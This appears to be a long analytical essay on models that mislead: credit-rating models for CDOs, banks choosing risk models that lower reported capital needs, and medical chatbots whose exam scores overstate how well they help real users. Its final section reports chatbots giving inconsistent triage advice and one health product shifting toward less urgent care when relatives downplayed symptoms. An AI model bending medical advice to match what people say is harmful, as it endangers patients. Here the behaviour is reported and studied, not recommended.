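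The agencies had based their default estimates on years when selective buyers of BBB tranches could still reject a bad pool. By 2006 CDOs were buying about 90% of the new BBB tranches backed by subprime loans, and their managers often had less than a day to examine the loans. Some managers still tried to be selective, and one told MacKenzie that his firm avoided Ameriquest's securities because it thought the lender's standards were poor. But managers had to fill their CDOs, and demand exceeded supply, so even lenders with bad reputations could sell their lower tranches. Selling loans had once been a way for many lenders to fund more lending, but it had become their reason for lending.

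Correlation may have risen for a related reason. Many subprime borrowers had loans with a low introductory rate and needed to refinance when it ended. As banks wrote down their mortgage securities, subprime lending more or less stopped, and borrowers in every state lost the chance to refinance at the same time. The model could not represent this because it assumed that the CDO market could not affect the economy.

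MacKenzie and Spears call this effect counterperformativity, meaning that using a model changes the world in a way that makes the model less accurate. In this case, the assumptions of low default rates and modest correlation helped produce a huge number of highly correlated defaults.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Three statistical studies cited by MacKenzie found that lenders screened applicants less carefully when they could sell the loans. He considers the specific claim about CDOs plausible but unproven, partly because CDOs were only one of several kinds of buyer for the upper tranches. The direction of the effect is much less doubtful, because removing the most demanding buyers from a market is unlikely to improve the loans.

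### More AAA than the model allowed

The ratings did not always follow the model, either. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using the own data of one agency, which they identified in a later article as S&P. For each CDO, they compared the share that S&P's main model allowed to be AAA with the share that S&P rated AAA.

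S&P's model was ordinary. In Griffin and Tang (2009), an earlier draft of the study, results from a simple copula simulation had a correlation of 0.82 with those from S&P's model. But the correlation between the AAA share in S&P's model and the AAA share in the finished deal was only 0.49. S&P had adjusted the AAA share upward in 84% of cases, and on average the AAA tranche exceeded the size the model implied by 12.1% of the whole deal.

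The adjustments were largest for deals with the smallest AAA share under the model. In the lowest fifth, the modeled share was 42.6% and S&P gave 69.4%. In the highest fifth, the adjustment was close to zero and the AAA share was 85.3%. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because if every deal ends up with a AAA tranche of roughly the same size, the gap has to be widest where the modeled share is lowest. But that doesn't explain why such different pools ended up with such similar tranches.

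Rating committees are supposed to use judgment, so going beyond a model isn't misconduct in itself. Moody's (2024) still leaves the final decision to a committee in its method for CDOs of this type. Griffin and Tang tested whether S&P's analysts had adjusted for strengths the model ignored, but manager experience, insurance, cash reserves and surplus collateral did not explain the adjustments. The CDOs with larger adjustments also went on to suffer more severe downgrades, which suggests that the adjustments did not reflect good judgment.

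S&P was also lenient in applying its own default standards. It set a maximum default probability for each grade, but before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the AA standard. Around that date, most new deals began to meet the AAA standard exactly, but S&P kept applying the looser standard when it reviewed old deals. The looser standard added about 2.7% to the AAA tranches, less than the adjustments did.

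Once Griffin and Tang accounted for both departures, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection beneath it for a BBB rating. In their draft, they estimate that BBB ratings would have cut the tranches' value by 20.1%, or about $86 billion across the 916 deals. For mortgage CDOs, even BBB was probably too high, because it still relies on the model's correlations and default rates.

### Shopping, catering and the agencies' defense

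The bank arranging a CDO chose which agencies would rate it, and the issuer paid them. The bank could therefore ask several agencies and keep the best ratings they offered, a practice known as rating shopping. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found some evidence of it in CDOs made from asset-backed securities. Tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. The paper called the evidence "suggestive" and warned that shopping might not explain the collapse, since most of the tranches were rated by two or three agencies.

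Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, reached a different result with 2,790 CDOs and several more years of data. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If each agency had kept to its standards and issuers had just hidden the bad ratings, tranches with two AAA ratings should have defaulted less often.

Researchers think the agencies catered to issuers by bending their standards to keep the business. In 716 deals where the researchers could see both agencies' inputs, the assumed default correlations differed by 57.2% on average, yet the AAA tranches were usually the same size. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P tended to raise its own figure by about 7%. Moody's also adjusted toward S&P, but by less. The agency that had originally judged a pool riskier later cut its ratings further.

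Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the Moody's team for these CDOs, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about the pressure. He had been able to refuse only one deal, which was especially doubtful, and the banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

There were warning signs inside S&P, too. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two S&P departments with different financial incentives, one that rated new CDOs and one that monitored them afterward. The first used more favorable assumptions, and the CDOs that benefited most from them were more likely to be downgraded.

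The agencies denied wrongdoing. Deven Sharma, S&P's president, told Congress in October 2008 that there was "no evidence of any misconduct by our analysts" and that virtually nobody had seen the crisis coming. The Securities and Exchange Commission had examined more than two million e-mails and found little beyond some embarrassing messages. In the best known, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it" and worried that the model missed half of a deal's risk.

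MacKenzie partly supports the agencies. He found no clear evidence that they had seen the danger in mortgage CDOs and ignored it for the fees, and he thinks habit explains a good deal of their behavior. This is convincing for the 0.3 correlation, which hardly anyone questioned at the time, but less so for the adjustments, because S&P had a stricter result from its own model and repeatedly moved from that result toward its competitor's.

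### Was the formula to blame?

In February 2009 *Wired* introduced an article by Felix Salmon with the words "The Formula That Killed Wall Street". The article focused on David X. Li, a statistician with actuarial training. Actuaries had used copulas to price annuities for married couples, because the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. Li saw that company defaults posed a similar problem and used copulas to model when different companies would fail.

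MacKenzie and Spears reply that Li's contribution had little to do with the disaster. The agencies mostly used older, simpler models that covered a single period, and S&P switched to a model like Li's only in December 2005. The agencies did more harm by separating the two teams, estimating defaults from a period of rising house prices, and treating mortgage securities like company debt. Banks used models from the same family for CDOs of company debt. Some lost about a billion dollars on those CDOs, but a global bank can survive a loss of that size.

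So the copula was usable for company debt, which it was built for, though "sound" might be too generous even there. MacKenzie thinks luck played a part, because easy CDO money loosened the terms of company loans but also financed takeovers of larger and safer firms. Luo and Tang of the University of Hong Kong tested a "frailty" model, which adds a hidden factor that can raise many borrowers' default risk at once. The two researchers found that, given enough past data, an agency using this model would on average have awarded AAA ratings to 12% less CDO debt.

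The agencies' version was unsound for mortgage CDOs, and correlation was only one of the problems. In June 2006 S&P's software assigned a BBB mortgage security a 0.488% chance of defaulting within three years, but 56% of the BBB subprime tranches issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted by July 2009 (see the first section). With S&P's default probability and a correlation of 0.3, Vasicek's formula puts the chance of that many defaults at less than one in two million. Raising the correlation to 0.8 makes it about one in 660. That is still very unlikely, so the default probability was almost certainly far too low as well.

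S&P made matters worse by departing from its model, but following the model would not have prevented losses on these securities. Cordell and colleagues put losses on mortgage CDOs at two-thirds of the amount issued. A AAA tranche could have escaped losses of that size only if it made up no more than a third of its deal. Even in the strictest fifth of Griffin and Tang's sample, S&P's model allowed AAA tranches to make up an average of 42.6% of the deal.

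## Banks that chose models for the numbers they gave

Bankers who designed CDOs around S&P's software were exploiting another firm's model. Banks also ran their own models, and the results determined how much traders earned, how much capital the bank needed and how large a position a desk could hold. The people who used these models often knew their faults and had reasons to leave some of them uncorrected.

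### Ten years of profit on the first day

Investment banks used the Gaussian copula to price and hedge CDOs of company debt, the product it suited best. Before the crisis, MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight quants, the specialists who built such models, and five gave an opinion of the copula. Only the most junior came close to defending it. Another, who was promoting a rival model, was asked what was unsatisfactory about the copula and joked, "I shall begin; we shall see if we run out of tape". Two of the other critics had made important technical contributions to the copula themselves.

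Their main complaint was about correlation. In the model, correlation is a property of the whole pool of debts, so a single value should reproduce the market price of every tranche, but it never did. Traders always needed a higher correlation for the super-senior tranche than for the middle ones, so they gave the tranches different values. The model then matched market prices exactly, but this violated its assumption that the pool has one correlation. One quant agreed with people who called the model "not a model but an elaborate interpolation".

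Until about 2005 the quants had no good alternative to the copula. Several then appeared, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank, a fairly small participant in the market, that had switched. The others kept the copula largely because of how they recorded profit.

Suppose a bank sells a client a ten-year deal for $100 million and uses its model to value the deal at $95 million. The bank can record the $5 million difference as profit at once, or record $500,000 a year for ten years. Traders' bonuses depended on recorded profit, and almost all traders would have left the bank before the ten years were up, so they wanted the whole amount recorded on the first day. They called this first-day profit "Day 1 P&L" (profit and loss). One interviewee said that in the early years of the market a single trade could produce $20 million of it.

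Accountants became stricter after Enron, an energy company that had recorded first-day profits indiscriminately, went bankrupt in 2001. They wanted valuations to use observable inputs, and they wanted the future income to be reasonably certain, which in practice meant hedged. The copula helped banks meet both requirements. Standardized CDO tranches traded widely enough to have market prices, and a quant could run the model backward to find the correlation that matched each price. Auditors accepted the result as an observed correlation, partly because the whole market used the same model. Risk controllers also used the model to calculate which hedges a trade needed, so a trader who followed it would usually look properly hedged.

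A quant with a better model would have struggled to use it. The model would have implied different hedges, which the risk controllers would have considered wrong. Other banks would still have been setting prices with the copula, so the position might have lost money for years before anyone could see that the model was right. Accountants could also spot unusual valuations through Totem, a service that sent banks the same hypothetical CDOs to price every month, then showed them one another's answers anonymously. Even J.P. Morgan, whose quants had devised the market-standard version of the copula, began using it internally only a year later, because everyone else had adopted it.

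A quant who was deeply uneasy about the copula told MacKenzie and Spears in January 2007 that a model's most important role in investment banking was as "a device for being able to book P&L". Without it, he said, the traders would leave for competitors.

The trade press discussed the mismatched correlations in 2005 and 2006, and the quants already knew about them, but publishing the model's limits did little to change its use. Users needed their accountants, risk controllers and competitors to change models at the same time, and even the crisis did not bring that about. When fear of a general collapse pushed up the cost of insuring super-senior tranches, on some days no correlation could reproduce market prices. Banks responded by dropping the assumption that creditors always recover 40% after a default, and kept the rest of the model.

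The quants had an obvious motive to say they had never been fooled, and five interviews is a small sample, but they took place before the crisis, so hindsight about 2008 did not shape them. Banks also had a respectable reason to use the copula. It was good at predicting what other banks would charge the next day, because those banks used it too. It was much weaker evidence of what a deal would earn over ten years, which was the profit the bank was recording.

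### Loans that looked safer on paper

Banks' own estimates also help determine how much capital they need. Under the first international rules, known as Basel I, a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to a shaky one. This encouraged banks to lend to shaky companies, which paid more interest. Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let banks calculate the capital they needed using their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default.

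The new formula was related to Vasicek's. For $100 million of loans to large companies, with the standard assumptions about recovery and a maturity of two and a half years, a bank needs about $9.2 million of capital if it estimates a 2% yearly chance of default, and about $7.4 million if it estimates 1%. A bank that reports 1% when the true figure is 2% therefore cuts its requirement by a fifth, although its loans are just as risky.

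Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what German banks did with this freedom. They used data on individual loans held by the Bundesbank, the German central bank. Because banks moved their lending to the new approach in stages, the researchers could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the older style of rule. Vig explained in an interview with IMFS, a research institute in Frankfurt, that tying capital to actual risk was meant to stop penalizing banks for holding very safe assets.

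The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, even though banks had to hold significantly less capital against them. Large banks gained most from the approach. Behn and colleagues found that these banks' capital charges fell and that they lent more, at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted it.

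Honest forecasting errors could explain some of this. A severe recession followed soon after the reform, and models built on data from earlier years would have predicted too few defaults. Comparing loans made at the same time under different rules partly addresses this problem, since the recession hit both groups, but the borrowers may still have differed.

Banks charged higher interest rates on loans made under the model-based approach, even though their models implied that these loans were less risky. If a bank believes that a borrower is safer, competition should push it to charge less. The higher rates suggest that the people setting prices knew about risk that the capital calculation left out. They do not prove that anyone lied, because loan officers and modelers work in different departments and may honestly disagree. Either way, the bank benefited, because it collected interest for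 a risky loan while holding only the capital required for a safe one.

### Counting the bad days

Regulators had a better way to check trading positions, because markets produce a profit or loss every day. During the years of the study described below, a large bank's basic capital requirement for market risk was

max( VaR yesterday, k × average VaR over the past 60 days )

where VaR is the 99% loss over ten days and k is normally 3. Banks usually got the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day VaR by √10. A steady one-day VaR of $10 million becomes about $32 million over ten days, so the bank needs about $95 million of capital.

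Regulators backtest the model by counting exceptions, the days on which the bank loses more than its one-day VaR. In a year of 250 trading days, an accurate 99% model should have two or three. A bank with up to four is in the green zone and keeps the multiplier of 3. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises and the bank has to defend its model. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where the multiplier reaches 4 and regulators may take away the bank's right to use its own model.

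Counting exceptions is an imprecise test. If exceptions are independent, an accurate model has an 11% chance of producing five or more in a year. A model that averages twice as many exceptions as it should still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

The penalty is also fairly small. In the green zone, an honest bank holds capital equal to 3 times its true VaR, while a bank that reports a fifth less than its true VaR holds 2.4 times. Even with the highest multiplier, the dishonest bank would hold only 3.2 times. It holds 20% less capital than the honest bank now, at the risk of holding 7% more later and facing more scrutiny. A bank that is short of capital this quarter may find that trade attractive.

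Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for banks that had under-reported their risk. They collected 497 quarterly observations of VaR and exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR) from 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Exceptions suit this purpose because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, which leaves its expected number of exceptions unchanged.

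The average of 0.54 exceptions a quarter was close to the 0.63 expected from an accurate model, but the rate was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterward. The banks were too cautious in calm markets and far too optimistic in the crisis. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate, with some simplifying assumptions, that such a bank underreported its VaR by about 20%.

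The main rival explanation is that a bad model can lose a bank money and produce exceptions at the same time, so low capital and exceptions would go together even if every bank were honest. For example, UBS, one of the banks in the sample, had as many as 25 exceptions in a single quarter, and the crisis was also reducing its capital. But the Swiss regulator's findings suggest overconfidence and poor data more than a plan to save capital.

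To deal with this, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. They left out 2007, to give banks time to update models that had proved inaccurate at the start of the crisis. They also controlled for recent exceptions, as a sign of a bad model. The link with low capital held each time. In another test, banks' VaR responded less to recent market volatility when their capital was low, as it would if they were choosing gentler assumptions. This result was statistically weaker.

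Their most ambitious test used the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four or more exceptions in the past three quarters could expect to end up in the yellow zone anyway, so it had less to lose from another exception. Such banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks likely to stay green. Among only the banks with two to seven recent exceptions, the averages were 2.48 and 0.50.

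This is suggestive, but the yellow group contained only 24 observations, and a record of exceptions is also evidence of a poor model. The test works only if the quality of models does not drop sharply just where the incentive changes. The researchers tried artificial borders elsewhere and found no similar effect, which supports this assumption. But their main result comes mostly from the crisis. When the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009 was excluded, with the same controls, the relationship with capital was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

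In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected information on banks' modeling choices. Reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank used, and banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. This is a plausible explanation for the under-reporting, because a bank with several defensible methods available can choose one that gives a lower number without falsifying anything.

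### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase switched to a method that gave a lower answer. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, held a very large portfolio of credit derivatives in London. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the affair in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), named after a trader known in the market as the "London Whale". The bank also published a review by its own management task force, and in January 2013 it agreed to consent orders with two federal regulators over the affair.

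That January, the portfolio pushed the entire bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary limit of $140 million. At the end of the month the investment office started using a new VaR model, and its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million without any sales. The traders kept buying, and during the first quarter the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

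The office had begun work on the new model in 2011, before the breach, when its staff already thought that the old model exaggerated the risk. The bank's model reviewers approved the new one, but the office had pressed them to finish quickly once the limit became a problem. The quant who built the model had never built a VaR model before, and it ran on a chain of spreadsheets that staff filled by copying and pasting data.

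The bank's task force found an error in one of the spreadsheet's formulas. To measure how much a rate had moved, the formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, it gave 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The error halved every movement the formula measured and probably lowered the VaR.

In April the bank published its first-quarter results without mentioning the change of model. In May it went back to the old model and raised the office's reported average VaR for the quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

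A correct VaR would not have predicted a loss of that size, which was almost 50 times even the higher figure. VaR measured the loss on a bad day, but this portfolio lost money for months because it was too big to sell. The higher figure mattered because it had been triggering warnings, as other risk measures had too. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly explained them away or raised the limits. The new model removed one obstacle to the trades, but managers who ignored the other measures might well have ignored VaR too.

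### Silicon Valley Bank's patient depositors

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, changed an assumption about its customers. It had invested much of their deposits in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The bank measured this risk with the economic value of equity, the present value of its assets minus the present value of what it owed, mostly to depositors.

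The measure depends heavily on how long the bank expects depositors to leave their money. A deposit that pays little interest and stays for years becomes more valuable to a bank when rates rise, because replacing it would cost more. This gain offsets part of the loss on the bonds.

Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets, $180 billion of deposits and $20 billion of equity. When interest rates rise slightly, a bond or deposit loses a share of its value roughly equal to its duration, a measure of its average life in years, multiplied by the rise. If the assets have a duration of four years and rates rise by 2 percentage points, the assets lose $16 billion. If the deposits have a duration of two years, their value falls by $7.2 billion, so the bank's equity falls by $8.8 billion, or 44%. If the bank assumes three years instead, the value of the deposits falls by $10.8 billion and equity falls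 by only $5.2 billion, or 26%. A bank that limits this loss to 30% of equity could therefore get back within its limit by changing the assumption, while still owning the same bonds.

Silicon Valley Bank did much the same thing. According to the Federal Reserve's review of April 2023, the bank had exceeded its limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Federal Reserve staff had recorded a breach in an internal supervisory report at the end of 2021, well before the bank failed. In April 2022 the bank increased the assumed duration of its deposits, which brought its measured risk back within the limit.

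The Federal Reserve called the new assumptions "counterintuitive". Interest rates had started to rise, and depositors usually move their money sooner when they can earn more elsewhere. The bank had a consultant's study of its deposits and some analysis of its own. But many of the deposits were new and came from an unusual group of customers, and there was little history to show how those customers would behave.

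Over the same period the bank removed hedges that would have protected it from rising rates. The Federal Reserve found that managers were focused on short-run profits and the danger that rates would fall. The bank had also failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, and it changed the assumptions in those tests as well. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it was selling securities and planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected requests for another $100 billion on March 10, the day regulators closed the bank.

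The run alone does not refute the assumption, which described how deposits would respond to interest rates, not to panic. But the assumption was weak on the evidence available in April 2022. Risk.net's *Hear no EVE, see no EVE* blamed "insouciance" more than deliberate arrogance, and noted that most US banks' public disclosures about rate risk still covered only earnings. A bank can expect higher earnings when rates rise even as its bonds lose a lot of value, so managers who watched earnings would have seen little danger.

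### Recalibration or gaming?

Banks should change their models as conditions change. When banks put newer market data into their VaR models in 2007, the figures rose, and no one would call that gaming. A change that lowers measured risk can be just as legitimate. The old JPMorgan model may have been too strict, and some depositors do stay for years.

Suspicious timing is the easiest sign to find, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a breached limit gives even an honest bank a reason to check its model, and sometimes the model will be wrong. It matters more whether the bank checks equally hard when the number is comfortable. Suppose errors are as likely to raise measured risk as to lower it, and that staff catch 80% of the errors that raise it, because traders complain, but only 20% of those that lower it. Four out of five of the remaining errors will then make the bank look safer,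 even though nobody has lied. JPMorgan's spreadsheet mistake may have survived this way.

One changed model is therefore weak evidence of intent, but a long record can be stronger evidence. If a bank corrects its models honestly, some corrections should raise its required capital. If nearly all of them reduce it, and they come when capital is short, chance is a poor explanation. The studies by Begley and Mariathasan and their colleagues can detect such a pattern because they cover many banks and many choices, but a pattern across banks can't prove that any particular bank chose its models for this reason.

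The best evidence of what a single bank believed is often another decision that depended on the same belief. The German banks' interest rates show how risky the banks thought the loans were when their own money was at stake. Silicon Valley Bank's decision to remove hedges is more ambiguous. It increased short-term profit, but a manager who sincerely believed that deposits would stay longer would also have wanted fewer hedges. Internal messages and candid interviews can settle such questions, but outsiders rarely see them until a bank has lost billions.

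Later results can test a model only if the bank has said in advance what it expects. JPMorgan could have run both VaR models side by side for several months and counted how often losses exceeded each figure. Silicon Valley Bank could have written down how many deposits it expected to lose for each rise in rates, then checked every quarter. Either test would have taken time, during which the breached limit would have stayed in force. That delay would have been acceptable to a bank that believed in its new model, but not to one that mainly wanted to keep buying or avoid selling.

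## Medical chatbots: test scores and results with real users

The banks that picked flattering models stood to gain from the results. A test score can mislead even when nobody has manipulated it, if the test leaves out the people who will use the model. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and surveys suggest that one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month. The exams measure medical knowledge, but whether someone with a sudden, terrible headache goes to the hospital also depends on what they type and how they interpret the reply.

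### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without users. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home. Participants had to say what kind of care they needed and which conditions they suspected.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions worth considering for each scenario. The scenarios included details irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to work out what mattered.

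The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups chatted with a language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which can search for information before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions directly.

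| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that it named one in somewhat under half of cases. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

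The drop from 95% to 34% is probably larger than the real loss in accuracy when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it appeared on the doctors' list, so a model that lists several conditions has more chances to match than the participants, who named only 1.33 on average. The gap was smaller on the question about the level of care, which allowed only one answer. The models alone averaged 56.3% on that question, and for Llama 3 the gap was not statistically significant.

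But 56.3% is a poor score for deciding whether someone needs an ambulance. These models were sound for naming likely conditions from a complete written description, but not for advising people where to seek care, even when tested without users.

### Where the information went missing

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Accuracy was therefore roughly 26 percentage points lower in the models' suggestions to users, and it fell by at least another 34 points between those suggestions and the users' final answers.

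To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single irrelevant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. In the worst example, two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

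Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these suggestions, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked at random. Some had asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model would discuss. One explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". Others coped well, and a few steered the conversation away from a mistake.

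A developer choosing a model for the public could not have relied on the scores in the first column of the table. Command R+ did worst alone. In conversation it named a relevant condition most often, but its users then listed the fewest relevant conditions. The differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that the model that did best alone was also the best one to talk to.

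### Exams and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam scores would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of licensing exam questions. The models mostly scored above 60%, the pass mark for humans. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Across models and scenarios, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did.

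The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They did better than the human participants, and their results varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

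The simulated scores only weakly predicted real users' choice of care and had no visible relationship to the conditions those users named. With only ten scenarios per model, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Simulated patients are still probably too easy for the chatbots, because one language model is writing for another and is likely to describe symptoms more completely than a worried person does. Several banks had a similar problem in 2007, when they calibrated their stress tests to the same data as their value at risk.

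### What Microsoft's 83% measures

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a much more impressive result in October, alongside a paper in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who decide together which questions to ask and which tests to order. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

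This test comes much closer to medical practice than an exam does. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes the test. The doctor or AI starts with very little information, asks questions, orders medical tests that each have a price, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A program called the Gatekeeper answers from the case file and makes up plausible results for any medical test the file does not mention. A second program, the Judge, checks the final diagnosis.

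The 83% therefore measures how well the system investigates a case when it can get a clear answer to every question. Unlike the Gatekeeper, a patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question, or play down chest pain. Someone using MAI-DxO at home would have to supply the information that the Gatekeeper supplied, then decide whether to act on the diagnosis. The Oxford participants had trouble with both steps.

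A hospital would probably do better than 36%, because the physicians in the study were generalists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or a team. The study does show that MAI-DxO is much better at diagnosis than one generalist with a search engine, which is remarkable. It did not measure treatment or patients' health.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system themselves, while physicians assess them independently. The study would show whether the system can get good information from real people. It would reveal less about what they would do with its advice if no doctor were involved.

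### Trials in clinics

Some trials with real patients have gone better than the Oxford study. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report for the specialist. In a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it. Specialists rated care coordination at 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without it, and patients found communication easier. Patients who used PreA alone did as well as those who had help from staff.

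So members of the public can use a medical chatbot successfully without help. PreA's developers designed it with local stakeholders for one job, taking the patient's history. Patients don't have to guess which symptoms matter, and a specialist interprets the result, which removes much of the work that the Oxford participants did badly. However, the trial's main outcomes were time and people's ratings, and a shorter consultation is only an improvement if the specialist still gets the diagnosis right.

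*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with AMIE, a Google system that talked to patients before urgent care appointments while a safety physician supervised in real time. Evaluators rated its communication highly, and 98% of the patients went on to their appointments. This was a feasibility study, and its patients may have been unusually engaged in their own care.

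*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of a tool for clinicians. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya to work with or without the tool, AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often make difficult decisions with no senior colleague to ask. AI Consult checks their notes as they type, raises a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful, and costs about four US cents per patient. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that she referred a child to a specialist because of the tool, and that the child otherwise "would have just gone home".

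Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and found that officers with the tool had more than 70% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. The effect on patients was less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The two groups' visits were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. These results make a modest benefit quite possible and a large one unlikely.

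An earlier study in the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI support. The clinics had learned from a previous version that the tool needed to step in at key decisions without wearing clinicians out with alerts.

A trial in Nigeria gives a reason to be cautious about expert reviews of notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, got feedback from a language model, and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

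The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes afterward preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. Because of the feedback, the workers dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but they also added tests for anemia and urinary tract infections that came back negative. A reviewer with only the notes can see whether a plan fits what the health worker wrote down, but not whether the health worker missed something. The gains in the Kenyan notes could partly reflect plans that fit the notes better without being better for the patients.

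### Would a stronger model close the gap?

The models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and much better ones now exist. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The Kenyan trial shows that results depend on more than the choice of model. According to Michigan Public, AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, one of the three models in the Oxford study, and it still improved the clinicians' notes.

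Stronger models should make fewer plain errors, such as giving the wrong phone number or the wrong level of care for a fully described case, but these errors persist. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on cases with agreed answers. For more than half of the emergencies, the product recommended a medical evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice often changed, mostly toward less urgent care, when family or friends had played down the symptoms. *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026) found that even strong models changed their recommendations when the patient's wording varied in clinically unimportant ways.

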